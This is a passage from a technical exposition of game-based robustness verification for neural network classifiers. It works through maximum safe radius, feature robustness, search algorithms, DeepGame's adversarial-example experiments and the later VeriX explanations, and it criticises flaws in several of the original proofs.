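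Using each grid point's own certified distance, instead of the same ½d(k,τ) for all points, can give a better result. In L∞ with τ = 0.1, nine grid points lie within 0.1 of α. The margin is 0.3 at (0.3, 0.4) and 0.4 at the other eight. Dividing by the Lipschitz constant of 3 gives certified distances of 0.1 and 0.133. Squares that extend 0.1 from each of the nine points cover everything within the true radius of 0.2 around α. The certificate at α alone covers only the points within 0.133.

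### How fast the grid grows

Wu and colleagues prove that the time needed to solve their games is polynomial in d/τ and exponential in n. In L∞, if d is a multiple of τ and every entry can move the full distance both up and down, the grid has

(2d/τ + 1)ⁿ

points. With two inputs, it has 441 points when d/τ is 10 and 1,681 when d/τ is 20, so halving the step makes the grid about four times as large. With 784 inputs, a grid that extends just one step in each direction already has 3⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10³⁷⁴.

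An L1 grid can be much smaller. With 784 inputs and d = τ, at most one entry can change, and only by one step, so the grid has at most 1,569 points. But a grid this small gives no useful lower bound. The bound is d − ½d(k,τ), and ½d(k,τ) is 392τ, so d must be larger than 392τ for the bound to be positive. The grid then includes every way of changing half of the entries by one step each, and there are more than 10²³⁴ ways just to choose those entries.

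A network whose scores can change quickly needs a finer grid. Doubling the Lipschitz constants halves the certified distances, so a user has to halve τ to keep the same coverage. The number of values per entry grows in proportion to the Lipschitz constant, so the total number of grid points grows with its nth power, and doubling the constant makes the grid about 2ⁿ times as large. Wu and colleagues' original paper describes the number of grid points as inversely proportional to the constant. Wu's thesis corrects this to "proportional", but that is true only of the number of values per entry.

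A search can also list every sequence of single steps, but the same point can then appear many times. For example, going from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5) takes two steps in x₁ and two in x₂, which can come in six orders. Wu and colleagues estimate that a full tree of such sequences has roughly 1,000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) nodes for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) for the photographs in ImageNet.

Searching part of the grid can give an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, since one adversarial grid point is enough. A lower bound from the covering argument requires checking every grid point within the chosen distance, which is feasible only when the input has very few entries or the search may change only a few of them.

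## Why the players cooperate in one formulation and compete in the other

Wu and colleagues search the grid by splitting each move into two choices, made by different players. They divide the input's entries into separate groups called features. Player I picks a feature, and Player II picks an entry in it and moves that entry up or down by one step τ. When both players want to end close to the original input, optimal play gives the finite maximum safe radius (FMSR). When Player I instead wants to end far from it, the game is meant to find another quantity, called feature robustness.

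### The rules of the game

Play starts at the original input α. Each turn goes as follows:

1. Player I looks at the current input and picks a feature.
2. Player II picks one entry of that feature and adds or subtracts τ.
3. Play stops if the new input belongs to the target class c, or if its distance from α is greater than the search limit d. Otherwise a new turn begins.

Player I is free to pick a different feature on every turn.

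The payoff is the distance from α to the final input, regardless of the path taken to reach it. A payoff greater than d means that play left the search region without finding an adversarial example. Player II always tries to minimize the payoff.

A player's strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play. Strategies may include random choices, in which case the payoff is an average. Wu and colleagues state that Player I needs neither randomness nor memory. This is because only the final input matters, so the best next move depends on the current input, not on how play reached it.

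The two-input network assigns label B when 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.3. One play starts at (0.2, 0.3) with τ = 0.1, and each input entry is a separate feature.

| Turn | Player I picks | Player II moves to | 2x₁ + x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 | A |
| 2 | x₂ | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.0 | A |
| 3 | x₁ | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 | A |
| 4 | x₂ | (0.4, 0.5) | 1.3 | B |

The payoff is 0.2 in L∞ and 0.4 in L1. In L∞ the players could not have lowered the payoff, because 0.2 is the maximum safe radius. In L1 they could have lowered it to 0.3 by picking x₁ three times, which leads to (0.5, 0.3).

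### When both players minimise

For the maximum safe radius, Player I minimises over features and Player II minimises over the moves within the chosen feature. This is equivalent to minimising over both choices at once, just as the smallest number in a table is also the smallest of the row minimums. A single player making both choices would therefore do exactly as well as the two players.

The players can reach any grid point with some sequence of moves, so best play ends at the nearest adversarial grid point. Wu and colleagues use this to prove that the value of the cooperative game equals the FMSR.

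The proof depends on Player I being able to switch features between turns. If Player I had to keep one feature for the whole game, the best L∞ payoff in the two-input network would be 0.3, from changing x₁ alone, instead of the true radius of 0.2.

Treating the problem as a game organises the search without changing the definition of the radius. An image usually has far fewer features than pixels, so a program can first choose a promising region and then decide which pixel to change. The same rules also apply to a second problem, in which Player I's aim is reversed.

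Wu and colleagues point out that the cooperative game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, but in the cooperative game both players gain from the same outcomes. The game is zero-sum only when Player I tries to make the distance large.

### When Player I maximises

Suppose Player I picks one feature at the start and has to keep it. Player II then looks for the nearest adversarial example that changes only entries in that feature. Player I, who wants this distance to be large, picks the feature in which it is largest. The result is the feature robustness (FR):

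FR = max over features λ of MSR(λ)

Here MSR(λ) is the maximum safe radius when only the entries of λ may change.

In the two-input network, the input reaches the boundary if x₁ alone changes by 0.3 or x₂ alone changes by 0.6. These distances are the same in L1, L2 and L∞, because the three norms agree on a change to a single entry. Player I picks x₂, so the feature robustness is 0.6.

| Norm | Both players minimise (MSR) | Only x₁ may change | Only x₂ may change | Player I maximises (FR) |
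|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L2 | about 0.268 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L∞ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the search limit d is 0.5, no permitted change to x₂ alone alters the label, so x₂ is a robust feature and the feature robustness is "greater than 0.5".

The maximum safe radius is never larger than the feature robustness:

MSR ≤ FR

An adversarial example that changes only one feature still counts towards the MSR, so the MSR is at most the radius of every feature, including the largest. Wu and colleagues call the MSR an absolute safety radius and the FR a relative one. At distances between the two, whether the attacker can produce an adversarial example depends on which feature they may alter.

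Bounds on the FR need different evidence from bounds on the MSR. An upper bound needs an adversarial example in every feature, because Player I could pick any of them, but a lower bound needs a proof for just one feature. In the two-input network, proving that changes of less than 0.6 to x₂ are safe is enough to show that the FR is at least 0.6.

The FR is a maximum, so it also depends only on the feature with the largest radius. An image whose four features have radii of 3, 4, 3 and 5 has the same FR as one whose features have radii of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Finding where an image is fragile therefore requires the radius of every feature.

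### What an attacker can do with a given budget

Wu and colleagues explain the FR by giving the attacker a budget d′, the largest change the attacker can afford, which is at most d. They distinguish three cases:

- If FR > d, at least one feature is robust. An attacker confined to that feature cannot change the label within the search limit.
- If FR ≤ d′, the attacker succeeds in every feature, so confining the attacker doesn't help.
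- If MSR ≤ d′ < FR ≤ d, the attacker succeeds when free to change anything, but fails when confined to a well-chosen feature. Wu and colleagues call the existence of adversarial examples "controllable" in this case.

If the budget is below the MSR, the attacker fails everywhere. The L1 figures for the two-input network, with a search limit of 1, show how the outcome changes with the budget:

| Budget d′ | Any entry may change | Only x₁ may change | Only x₂ may change |
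|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Label is safe | Label is safe | Label is safe |
| 0.4 | Attacker succeeds | Attacker succeeds | Label is safe |
| 0.7 | Attacker succeeds | Attacker succeeds | Attacker succeeds |

Their example is a picture of a cat divided into four features, with distance measured for simplicity by the number of changed pixels. The nearest adversarial example changes two pixels. An attacker restricted to a single feature must change three pixels in "Sky", four in "Trees", three in "Cat" or five in "Grass". The MSR is therefore 2 and the FR is 5. The two pixels must lie in different features, since changing two pixels within any one feature is not enough.

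With a search limit of 4, "Grass" is robust. With a limit of 10 and a budget of 7, every feature is fragile. With the same limit and a budget of 4, the attacker can succeed in "Sky", "Trees" or "Cat" but not in "Grass".

Wu and colleagues write that when FR > d, restricting changes to the robust features rules out adversarial examples. This is true if only one robust feature changes, but it can fail if several change together. In the two-input network with the L∞ norm and d = 0.25, both entries are robust, since their separate radii are 0.3 and 0.6, but raising both by 0.2 changes the label.

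Wu's thesis gives a practical reason for studying features. A driver reading a road sign ignores what surrounds it, but some well-trained networks rely more on background pixels than on the main object. Measuring each region separately would show this reliance.

The thesis also suggests a use for the weakest feature. Wu argues that if "Cat" is the weakest feature of a picture and a small ink stain there leaves the label unchanged, the same stain in any other feature is harmless too. That conclusion requires a proof that no change of that size within "Cat" alters the label, because a different stain of the same size might. Even then, it applies only to stains that stay inside one feature. In the example with four features, a two-pixel change can alter the label only if it spans two features.

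### How the choice of features affects the result

The definition requires only that every entry belong to exactly one feature. Features don't have to correspond to objects, and different ways of dividing the entries into features give different values of FR for the same network and image.

If the whole input is a single feature, Player I has no choice and the FR equals the MSR. Dividing a feature into smaller ones can raise the FR but never lower it, because Player II can change fewer entries in each part, so each part's radius is at least as large as the original feature's. In the two-input network with the L1 norm, splitting a feature that contains both entries into two raises the FR from 0.3 to 0.6.

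At the other extreme, every pixel is its own feature. The FR then equals the radius of the least influential pixel. For most photographs this would probably be "greater than d", since some corner pixel is unlikely to change the label by itself. We would learn almost nothing about the network from that result.

Wu and colleagues show three ways to draw the features:

- A saliency map measures how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. Pixels of similar influence form a feature.
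- SIFT (Scale Invariant Feature Transform) is a standard method for finding distinctive points in an image. It doesn't use the network at all.
- Superpixels are clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.

Grouping pixels by influence puts the least influential ones together, so at least one feature is likely to have a large radius. It also makes the features depend on the network. If an engineer compares two networks on the same photograph using features from each network's own saliency map, a higher FR for one network might come from how its map divides the picture. Using the same SIFT features or superpixels for both networks avoids this.

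### Switching features during play

So far Player I has had to keep one feature, but Wu and colleagues' rules allow Player I to switch features on every turn. This freedom is necessary in the cooperative game, but it can change the answer in the competitive game.

Their formal definition of FR is a recursion. Leaving out the search limit, it is

FR(α) = max over features λ of min over α′ of ( ‖α − α′‖ + FR(α′) )

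where α′ differs from α only within λ, and FR is 0 at an adversarial example. Player I picks a feature, Player II changes it by any amount, and the process repeats from the new input, adding up the lengths of the changes.

If the process ends, this recursion gives the same number as the simple formula. Player II can jump straight to the nearest adversarial example in the chosen feature, which keeps the total at or below the largest MSR(λ). Player I can pick the feature with the largest MSR(λ) every time, and several jumps to an adversarial example are together at least as long as a direct jump, so the total can't be smaller than that value either.

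The game differs from the recursion only in that Player II can move just one entry by one step before Player I chooses again. A small example shows that the game can give the wrong value on the grid, although Wu and colleagues state as a theorem that it gives the right one.

In this example, a network's input has two entries, x₁ and x₂. Its score for A is always 0.3, its score for B is the larger of |x₁ − 0.5| and |x₂ − 0.5|, and ties go to B. A small ReLU network can compute these scores exactly. The original input is (0.5, 0.5), so the label changes as soon as either entry has moved by 0.3 in either direction. Each entry is a separate feature with a radius of 0.3, so the MSR and the FR are both 0.3. A grid with τ = 0.1 gives the same values.

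Now let the players take turns, with the L1 norm and d = 1. Player I picks x₁ twice, and Player II raises it each time:

1. At (0.7, 0.5), one more step in x₁ would end the game with a payoff of 0.3.
2. Player I picks x₂ instead, so Player II has to move to (0.7, 0.6) or (0.7, 0.4).
3. Both of these inputs are already 0.3 from the start, and both still have label A.
4. If Player II now gets to raise x₁ to 0.8, the payoff is 0.4.

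Player II can't avoid this by playing differently. A payoff of 0.3 requires one entry to be three steps from its starting value while the other is unchanged. Player I can prevent this by never picking an entry that is two steps away while the other is unchanged. Player II then has to accept at least 0.4 or keep playing forever.

Player I can force an even higher payoff by always picking an entry that is less than two steps away, if there is one. The game can then end only after both entries are two steps away, and the last step brings the payoff to 0.5, compared with the FR of 0.3.

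Another problem is that play may never end. Player II can raise an entry by 0.1 and lower it again the next time Player I offers it, so that the input never reaches class B or gets further than d from the start. Wu and colleagues claim that every infinite play reaches a point at which it can stop, and note that a fixed step size rules out ever smaller changes, but it doesn't rule out going back and forth. Their definition gives such a play no payoff, so a player can't compare it with a payoff of 0.5.

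A rule against undoing earlier changes would make every play finite, but the payoff would still be wrong. Player I could pick x₁ twice and x₂ twice, and the fifth move would end the game with a payoff of 0.5. A finer grid makes the error larger. With τ = 0.01, Player I can move both entries 0.29 away from their starting values before the final step, which gives a payoff of 0.59.

The search limit d can turn this error into a false conclusion about safety. If d is 0.4, the fifth move ends at distance 0.5, outside the search region. The payoff is then greater than d, which is supposed to mean that some feature is robust, even though both features have adversarial examples at distance 0.3.

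The effect depends on the norm. In L2, the forced payoff is about 0.36. In L∞, every play that ends at an adversarial example has a payoff of 0.3, because only the largest change counts, so Player I gains nothing by switching.

The proof of the theorem relies on the payoff depending only on the final input, so that the order of the moves does not matter. This holds when both players want the same final input, because they can agree to make the necessary moves in any order. But if Player I opposes Player II, it can refuse to offer the feature that Player II needs. Player II may then be unable to reach the nearest adversarial example, even if some play on the grid ends there.

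The problem doesn't appear in every network. In the original two-input network with the L1 norm, Player II can raise whichever entry Player I picks. Every such step raises 2x₁ + x₂ by at least 0.1, so the game ends within six steps and the payoff is at most 0.6, which is the correct FR.

Either of two simple changes repairs the definition: Player I can commit to one feature for the whole game, or Player II can make a complete change to the chosen feature in a single turn. Both give 0.3 in the example with the switch. Commitment fits the rest of Wu and colleagues' work better, because in both the cat picture and their experiments they find a radius for each feature and take the largest.

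Commitment also makes the competitive problem smaller than the cooperative one, because a program can examine each feature separately. If a 784-pixel image has ten features of about 78 pixels each, a grid that extends one step in each direction has about 10³⁷ points per feature, compared with 10³⁷⁴ for the whole image. Both are too many to search completely, but smaller features can make a complete search feasible.

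Wu and colleagues claim the same error bound for the FR on a grid as for the FMSR, under the same condition on the margins. The same objection applies, because in L1 and L2 the condition can hold only if the grid contains no adversarial example, and then there is no finite FR to bound.

### The roles in the first version

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduced the game. Player I chose features there too, but always tried to minimise the distance. Player II, whose aim could vary, chose the pixels and whether to make them lighter or darker. It could cooperate with Player I, oppose it or act as "nature", which picks pixels at random with a preference for those near distinctive points in the image.

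| Version | Player I, who picks features | Player II, who picks the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, cooperative | Minimises the distance | Minimises the distance |
| 2017, adversarial | Minimises the distance | Maximises the distance |
| 2017, nature | Minimises the distance | Acts at random |
| 2018, maximum safe radius | Minimises the distance | Minimises the distance |
| 2018, feature robustness | Maximises the distance | Minimises the distance |

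The two cooperative games have the same aim, but the two competitive games have different aims because the opponent controls a different choice in each. In the 2018 game, the opponent decides where a change may happen, and Player II still looks for the most damaging change there. In the 2017 game, the opponent decides what the change is, which makes Player I much less likely to succeed.

In the two-input network, an opposing Player II can lower whichever entry Player I picks. The input then moves away from class B on every turn until the entries reach 0, where they stay. Player I never reaches an adversarial example, although one lies only 0.3 away in L1. This version therefore can't measure the robustness of a feature.

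Wicker and colleagues propose reporting an interval from the distance found with a cooperative Player II to the distance found with an adversarial one, with the result for a random Player II in between. The lower end is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, but in the two-input network the upper end would not correspond to any adversarial example. In their own experiments, Player II cooperates.

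The payoff also changed. In the 2017 version, Player I maximises 1 divided by the distance. This leads to the same choices as minimising the distance if neither player acts at random, but it can lead to different choices if Player II does. Suppose one feature leads to a distance of 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and another always leads to 0.4. Player I prefers the first feature because its average of 1 divided by the distance is 3.125, compared with 2.5 for the second. But the first feature's average distance is 0.5, which is worse than 0.4.

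The 2018 version removes nature from the game and uses the distance itself as the payoff. Wu and colleagues say the earlier work introduced the game for the cooperative case. Its definitions already allowed an opponent, so the new element was a competitive Player I.

### Other games with similar names

"Cooperative game" has a different meaning here than it usually does in game theory, where it refers to a game in which players can form coalitions and the main problem is how to divide what a coalition earns. One solution, the Shapley value, gives each player the average amount they add, over every order in which the players could join.

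Wu and colleagues mention a method by Lundberg and Lee that uses Shapley values to explain a network's decisions. It treats the features as players and divides the network's score among them. For example, when the two-input network's input goes from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5), the score for B rises from 0 to 0.4. Changing x₁ adds 0.2 if it is changed before x₂ and 0.4 if it is changed after, so its share is the average, 0.3. Changing x₂ adds 0 if it is changed first and 0.2 if it is changed second, so its share is 0.1. These shares measure how much each entry contributed to this one change. They are not distances, and they don't show whether a smaller change would also alter the label.

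Adversarial training is a different game. An attacker changes the training inputs to maximise the network's error, and a trainer adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. In the games of Wu and colleagues, the weights stay fixed, so Player I can restrict where an attacker makes changes but can't make the network more robust. Huang and colleagues accordingly list adversarial training among defences and the two-player game among verification methods.

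### From robust features to verified explanations

In 2022, Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett introduced VeriX, a method for finding which features can vary together without changing the label. It divides an input's features into two sets. A verifier proves that the label stays the same when the features in one set each change by up to ε, in any combination, and the others keep their values. The features that must stay fixed form the explanation of the network's decision.

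VeriX goes through the features one at a time. It uses the verifier to check whether an adversarial example exists when the next feature varies along with all those already allowed to vary. If none exists, the feature joins that set. Otherwise, it becomes part of the explanation.

For the two-input network at (0.2, 0.3), with the L∞ norm and ε = 0.25, VeriX's explanation depends on which entry it starts with. If it starts with x₁, that entry can vary freely, because raising it by 0.25 raises 2x₁ + x₂ by only 0.5, and reaching the boundary takes a rise of 0.6. Releasing x₂ as well would allow a rise of 0.75, so x₂ has to stay fixed and is the explanation. If VeriX starts with x₂, then x₂ can vary and x₁ is the explanation.

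Both explanations are correct, and neither contains an unnecessary feature. An input can therefore have several verified explanations, and on larger inputs their sizes can differ. VeriX first tries the features with the least effect on the network's output, which tends to leave fewer features in the explanation.

The explanation also depends on ε. At ε = 0.15, both entries can vary at once without altering the label, so the explanation is empty. At ε = 0.35, changing x₁ alone can alter the label, so x₁ is the explanation whichever entry comes first.

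Feature robustness can't capture these distinctions. At ε = 0.25 it shows that each entry is safe to change separately, whereas VeriX also shows that changing them together is not safe. This extra information requires a verifier query for each feature, and the queries get harder as more features vary.

Much of the later research is about reducing that computation. In 2024, Min Wu, Barrett and colleagues published VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time. In 2025, Shahaf Bassan, Guy Katz and colleagues proposed first explaining a simplified version of the network that covers all the behaviour of the original. Any set of fixed features that guarantees the label in the simplified network also guarantees it in the original. The method adds detail back only where the simplified network is too coarse to give a small explanation.

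## Solving the two games and what the experiments found

The grid around an image has far too many points for a program to check them all. Wu and colleagues use three search methods that examine part of the grid and report bounds, which improve the longer the program runs. A\* search gives lower bounds for the cooperative game, and alpha–beta search gives lower bounds for the competitive game. Monte Carlo tree search, which plays random moves, gives upper bounds for both games. The worked examples use the two-input network with the original input (0.2, 0.3), τ = 0.1 and, unless stated otherwise, the L1 norm.

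### A\* search for the cooperative game

A\* is a standard method for finding shortest routes. It keeps a list of points it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the smallest estimated total:

distance from the original input + margin / K

K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, which is 2 in L1. The second term is the Lipschitz certificate at the current point, so the input has to move at least that much further before the label can change.

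| Point | Distance so far | Margin | Margin / 2 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The original input has four neighbours, each one step up or down in a single entry. All four have a margin of 0.4, so each has an estimated total of 0.3. The search goes from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.3) and then to the adversarial example (0.5, 0.3), both with totals of 0.3. It never explores (0.3, 0.4), whose total is 0.35.

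When (0.5, 0.3) comes to the front of the list, no other point has a total below 0.3. No adversarial example on the grid can be closer, so the finite maximum safe radius (FMSR) is 0.3. The search explores at most six points before it stops, whereas a search in order of distance alone would first explore all 13 points within 0.2.

This reasoning fails if the estimate of the remaining distance is ever too high. Suppose a user sets K to 2/3 instead of 2, which triples the estimates. The four neighbours now have totals of 0.7. If the search explores (0.2, 0.4) first, it continues to (0.3, 0.4) with a total of 0.65 and (0.4, 0.4) with 0.45, and stops at (0.4, 0.5), which is 0.4 away. It never reaches (0.5, 0.3), because the inflated total at (0.3, 0.3) keeps (0.3, 0.3) at the back of the list.

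The estimate must also be 0 at an adversarial example. Wu and colleagues' formula uses the margin of whichever class the network assigns, so it is positive wherever the wrong class is clearly ahead. Used as written, it can make the search skip a close adversarial example and return a more distant one.

A further problem in norms other than L1 is that the total can be too high. Wu and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the distance still to go, but the two distances need not add up to the direct distance from the original input. In L∞, K is 3, so all four neighbours have a total of 0.1 + 0.4/3, or about 0.233. The FMSR is only 0.2, since a step in x₂ adds no distance once x₁ has moved as far. A lower bound taken from these totals would therefore be wrong. Ordering the points by distance alone is safe in every norm but takes longer.

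### Steps, distances and the points between

Wu and colleagues raise their lower bound one level of the game tree at a time. When the program has checked everything within a given number of steps, it reports that level's distance from the original input as the new bound. They justify this by saying that all points on a level are equally far from the original input.

In L1, points reached in the same number of steps are equally far from the input, as long as no step undoes an earlier one. This does not hold in L2, where two steps can lead to (0.4, 0.3), at distance 0.2, or to (0.3, 0.4), at distance 0.141. The nearest adversarial example on the grid in L2 is (0.4, 0.5), which is four steps and 0.283 away. Another adversarial example, (0.5, 0.3), takes only three steps but is 0.3 away, so a search that stopped at the first level with an adversarial example would return 0.3 instead of 0.283.

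The difference grows with the number of entries. A hundred steps cover an L2 distance of 100τ if they are all in one entry, but only 10τ if each is in a different entry. So after 99 levels without an adversarial example, the lower bound on an image's grid is 10τ.

A lower bound on the FMSR may be larger than the maximum safe radius. If the Lipschitz certificates cover the gaps between the grid points, subtracting half the diagonal of a grid cell from that bound gives a lower bound on the maximum safe radius.

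### Alpha–beta search for the competitive game

Alpha–beta search solves two-player games without examining moves that can't affect the result. Suppose each entry is a feature and Player I must commit to one. The program examines x₂ first and finds that the label changes after six steps, at (0.2, 0.9), so Player I can be sure of a payoff of 0.6. It then examines x₁ and finds an adversarial example three steps up, at distance 0.3.

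Player II can therefore keep the payoff for x₁ at 0.3 or less. Player I already has a better choice, so the program drops x₁ without checking what happens when x₁ falls. The feature robustness (FR) is 0.6.

How much work the program can skip depends on which feature it searches first. Starting with x₁ establishes only that Player I can get 0.3, so the program still has to search x₂ all the way to 0.6. The program skips little work when each feature has one entry, but in a feature with 78 pixels, a single close adversarial example can make an enormous search unnecessary.

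A program that stops early can still report a lower bound. If up to two steps in x₂ leave the label unchanged, the FR on the grid is at least 0.3, regardless of the results for x₁. In Wu and colleagues' version, Player I chooses again after every step, so a complete search solves the game with switching, whose value can be higher than the FR.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search builds part of the game tree and uses random play to decide where to look next. Each round has four stages:

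1. Starting from the original input, the program follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a point it has not expanded.
2. It adds the possible next moves to the tree.
3. From each new point, it plays random moves until it finds an adversarial example or leaves the search region.
4. It records the final distance at every earlier point on the path.

In the first stage, the program chooses moves at random but favours those with a short average distance and those it has rarely tried. Wu and colleagues give each move the weight

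d / (average distance) + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move and N is the total for all moves from that point. Suppose d is 1 and the program has tried x₁ and x₂ twice each, with average distances of 0.4 and 0.6. The weights are 2.5 + 1.18 for x₁ and 1.67 + 1.18 for x₂, so it picks x₁ with a probability of 56%. As the number of tries grows, the second term keeps it from abandoning a move after a few unlucky games.

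In the cooperative game, any random game that ends at an adversarial example gives a valid upper bound on the maximum safe radius. This holds even if the players played badly, because the program has found an actual adversarial example and measured its distance from the input. More rounds can tighten the bound but never loosen it.

Wu and colleagues claim that the results are also upper bounds in the competitive game, and say the proof is similar. But if Player I plays badly, the payoff can be lower than the true value. Suppose Player I picks x₂ for the first move and the random moves that follow raise x₁ three times. The game ends at (0.5, 0.4), with a payoff of 0.4. If the best result after starting with x₁ is 0.3, the program reports the larger of the two, 0.4, as an upper bound. The true value is 0.6, which Player I gets by picking x₂ every time.

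Restricting each random game to a single feature fixes this. Every adversarial example then gives a valid upper bound on that feature's radius, and the largest of these bounds is an upper bound on the FR. In the example, games restricted to x₁ give 0.3 and games restricted to x₂ give 0.6. This version matches the description of the experiments, in which the program keeps a separate upper bound for every feature and takes the maximum.

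### DeepGame's bounds on images

Wu and colleagues implemented the searches in a program called DeepGame and ran it on neural networks with four convolutional layers. The networks correctly classified 99.36% of the MNIST test images and 78.30% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

For one MNIST image of a 4, DeepGame found that the maximum safe radius was between 0.012 and 2.84 in L2 distance. The upper bound is about equal to changing eight pixels from black to white, and the lower bound to changing one pixel by three of its 255 brightness steps. Each round of Monte Carlo tree search took minutes, while A\* rounds took minutes at first and hours once the tree had grown.

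Even the lower bound of 0.012 applies only to the grid. Half the diagonal of a grid cell is 14τ in L2 for a 784-pixel image, and subtracting this from 0.012 leaves a positive number only if τ is below about 0.00086, which is less than a quarter of a brightness step.

The bounds stay far apart because a fixed number of search rounds covers a smaller part of the grid when more pixels can change. In a further test on the same image, Wu and colleagues divided it into ten features and allowed changes in two of them, then in more, until all ten could change. With the computation fixed at 10 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search and 1,000 of A\*, the gap between the bounds widened as the number of pixels grew.

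For the competitive game, they divided a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship into ten features by how strongly each pixel affected the network's output. The upper bound on the FR fell over three rounds:

| Round | Feature with the largest upper bound | Upper bound on the FR (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feature 4 | 2.38 |
| 2 | Feature 8 | 1.94 |
| 3 | Feature 9 | 1.75 |

The feature changes because the FR depends on the most robust feature. Once the program finds a closer adversarial example in feature 4, another feature has the largest bound. After three rounds, an attacker with an L2 budget of 1.75 could change the label through any single feature. Wu and colleagues also report that at least one feature was robust at 0.48. In the three most influential features, changing a single entry was enough to alter the label.

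On a traffic sign labelled "speed limit 70", Monte Carlo tree search found no adversarial example in at least one feature. Wu and colleagues count this as a win for Player I and call the feature robust. But the search is random, so its failure does not prove that the feature has no adversarial example within the search limit. The result shows more about the weak features, since for five of them, changing one pixel changed the label.

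### The comparison in L0

DeepGame can also serve as an attack. Wu and colleagues compared it with five other programs on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes. They counted the pixels changed:

| Program | MNIST, mean pixels | MNIST, mean seconds | CIFAR-10, mean pixels | CIFAR-10, mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
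| Carlini–Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

Ruan and colleagues wrote L0-TRE, and Wicker and colleagues wrote SafeCV for the first version of the game. DLV searches a network layer by layer, and JSMA changes the pixels with the most influence on the output. DeepGame found the closest adversarial examples on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE did slightly better than DeepGame and was about 20 times faster.

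These distances are only upper bounds, because DeepGame ran A\* with estimates multiplied by a constant to reach adversarial examples sooner, much like the example with K = 2/3. Wu and colleagues also exclude the L0 norm from their guarantees. The step τ was 1, so a single move took a pixel value to 0 or 1, which suits L0 because it ignores the size of each change.

The settings may also have affected the ranking. DeepGame was limited to an L0 distance of 30 and L0-TRE to 100. Each program's average includes only the adversarial examples it found, so an image that needed a distance above 30 could be missing from DeepGame's average but raise L0-TRE's. The Carlini–Wagner attack ran for at most 100 iterations, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 steps per round in their own experiments. The comparison dates from 2018, so it leaves out later L0 attacks such as Fast Minimum-Norm.

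### A network for traffic lights

Wu and colleagues also tested the network that won Nexar's public contest to recognise traffic lights in dashboard photographs. The company released more than 18,000 images labelled "red", "green" or "no light" for the contest. The winning network was over 90% accurate.

DeepGame changed an image's label by altering an average of 4.85 of its 37,632 entries. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light "green" with 90% confidence. In a separate test on 1,000 images, the network initially gave about half a label other than "green". The search changed the label of every one of these to "green", with an average L0 distance of 3.23. This average can be lower than the first, even though the target label was fixed, because it excludes images the network already labelled "green".

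These results don't depend on a Lipschitz constant or grid guarantee, because each adversarial example can be checked by running the network on it. The changes were made to the stored image, so the results don't show that altering a real traffic light could cause the same error. Wu and colleagues also point out that a car's controller would use other sensors.

### Videos

Wu and Kwiatkowska applied the cooperative game to a network that recognises human actions in video. They used videos from UCF101, which has 13,320 clips in 101 classes, and gave the network one frame per second. Player I picks the optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel) between two successive frames, and Player II changes it. The radius is therefore the smallest change in optical flow that alters the label.

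| Video | Lower bound (L2) | Upper bound (L2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer throw | 52.95 | 5,670.31 | 107 |
| Floor gymnastics | 146.61 | 2,100.45 | 14 |

The numbers are large partly because they combine the changes at every pixel of every flow. The frames have 224 × 224 pixels, so a change of 1 in one motion value at each pixel of a single flow has an L2 size of 224. These radii can't be meaningfully compared with those measured in pixel brightness.

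A gradient-based search computes the upper bounds, in place of Monte Carlo tree search. The classifier labeled the adversarial example for the hammer throw video "front crawl" with 99.86% confidence. Computing the gradients took about 30 minutes per frame.

Wu and Kwiatkowska use A\* to compute lower bounds on the FMSR. By their theorem, the true maximum safe radius can be smaller than the FMSR by as much as half the diagonal of a grid cell, which is 112τ in L2 for a single flow with one value per pixel. The lower bounds may therefore not cover every input within the computed distance, although Wu and Kwiatkowska state that they do, and "not just a discrete subset".

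The search adds the width of a grid cell to every point's distance instead of dividing the margin by K. Because this width is the same everywhere, the search should still explore points in order of distance. If each step changes one value, a single flow has about 100,000 possible first steps, all closer than a second step in the same direction. The 1,000 rounds used for the hammer throw could not have covered them, so it is hard to see how the reported bound could rise far beyond one step.

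The method is more practical for changes with few degrees of freedom. Wu and Kwiatkowska let the search brighten every pixel of a frame by the same amount, which leaves only one number per frame to vary. After ten rounds, the lower bound for the hammer-throw video, measured on the frames themselves, was 548.68. Brightening a frame barely affected the apparent motion, so a radius measured on optical flow would hardly reflect this change.

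### Text

Words have no brightness to adjust, as pixels do, so La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, measure distance using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The radius for one word is the smallest distance its embedding must move to change the text's label, with the other words fixed.

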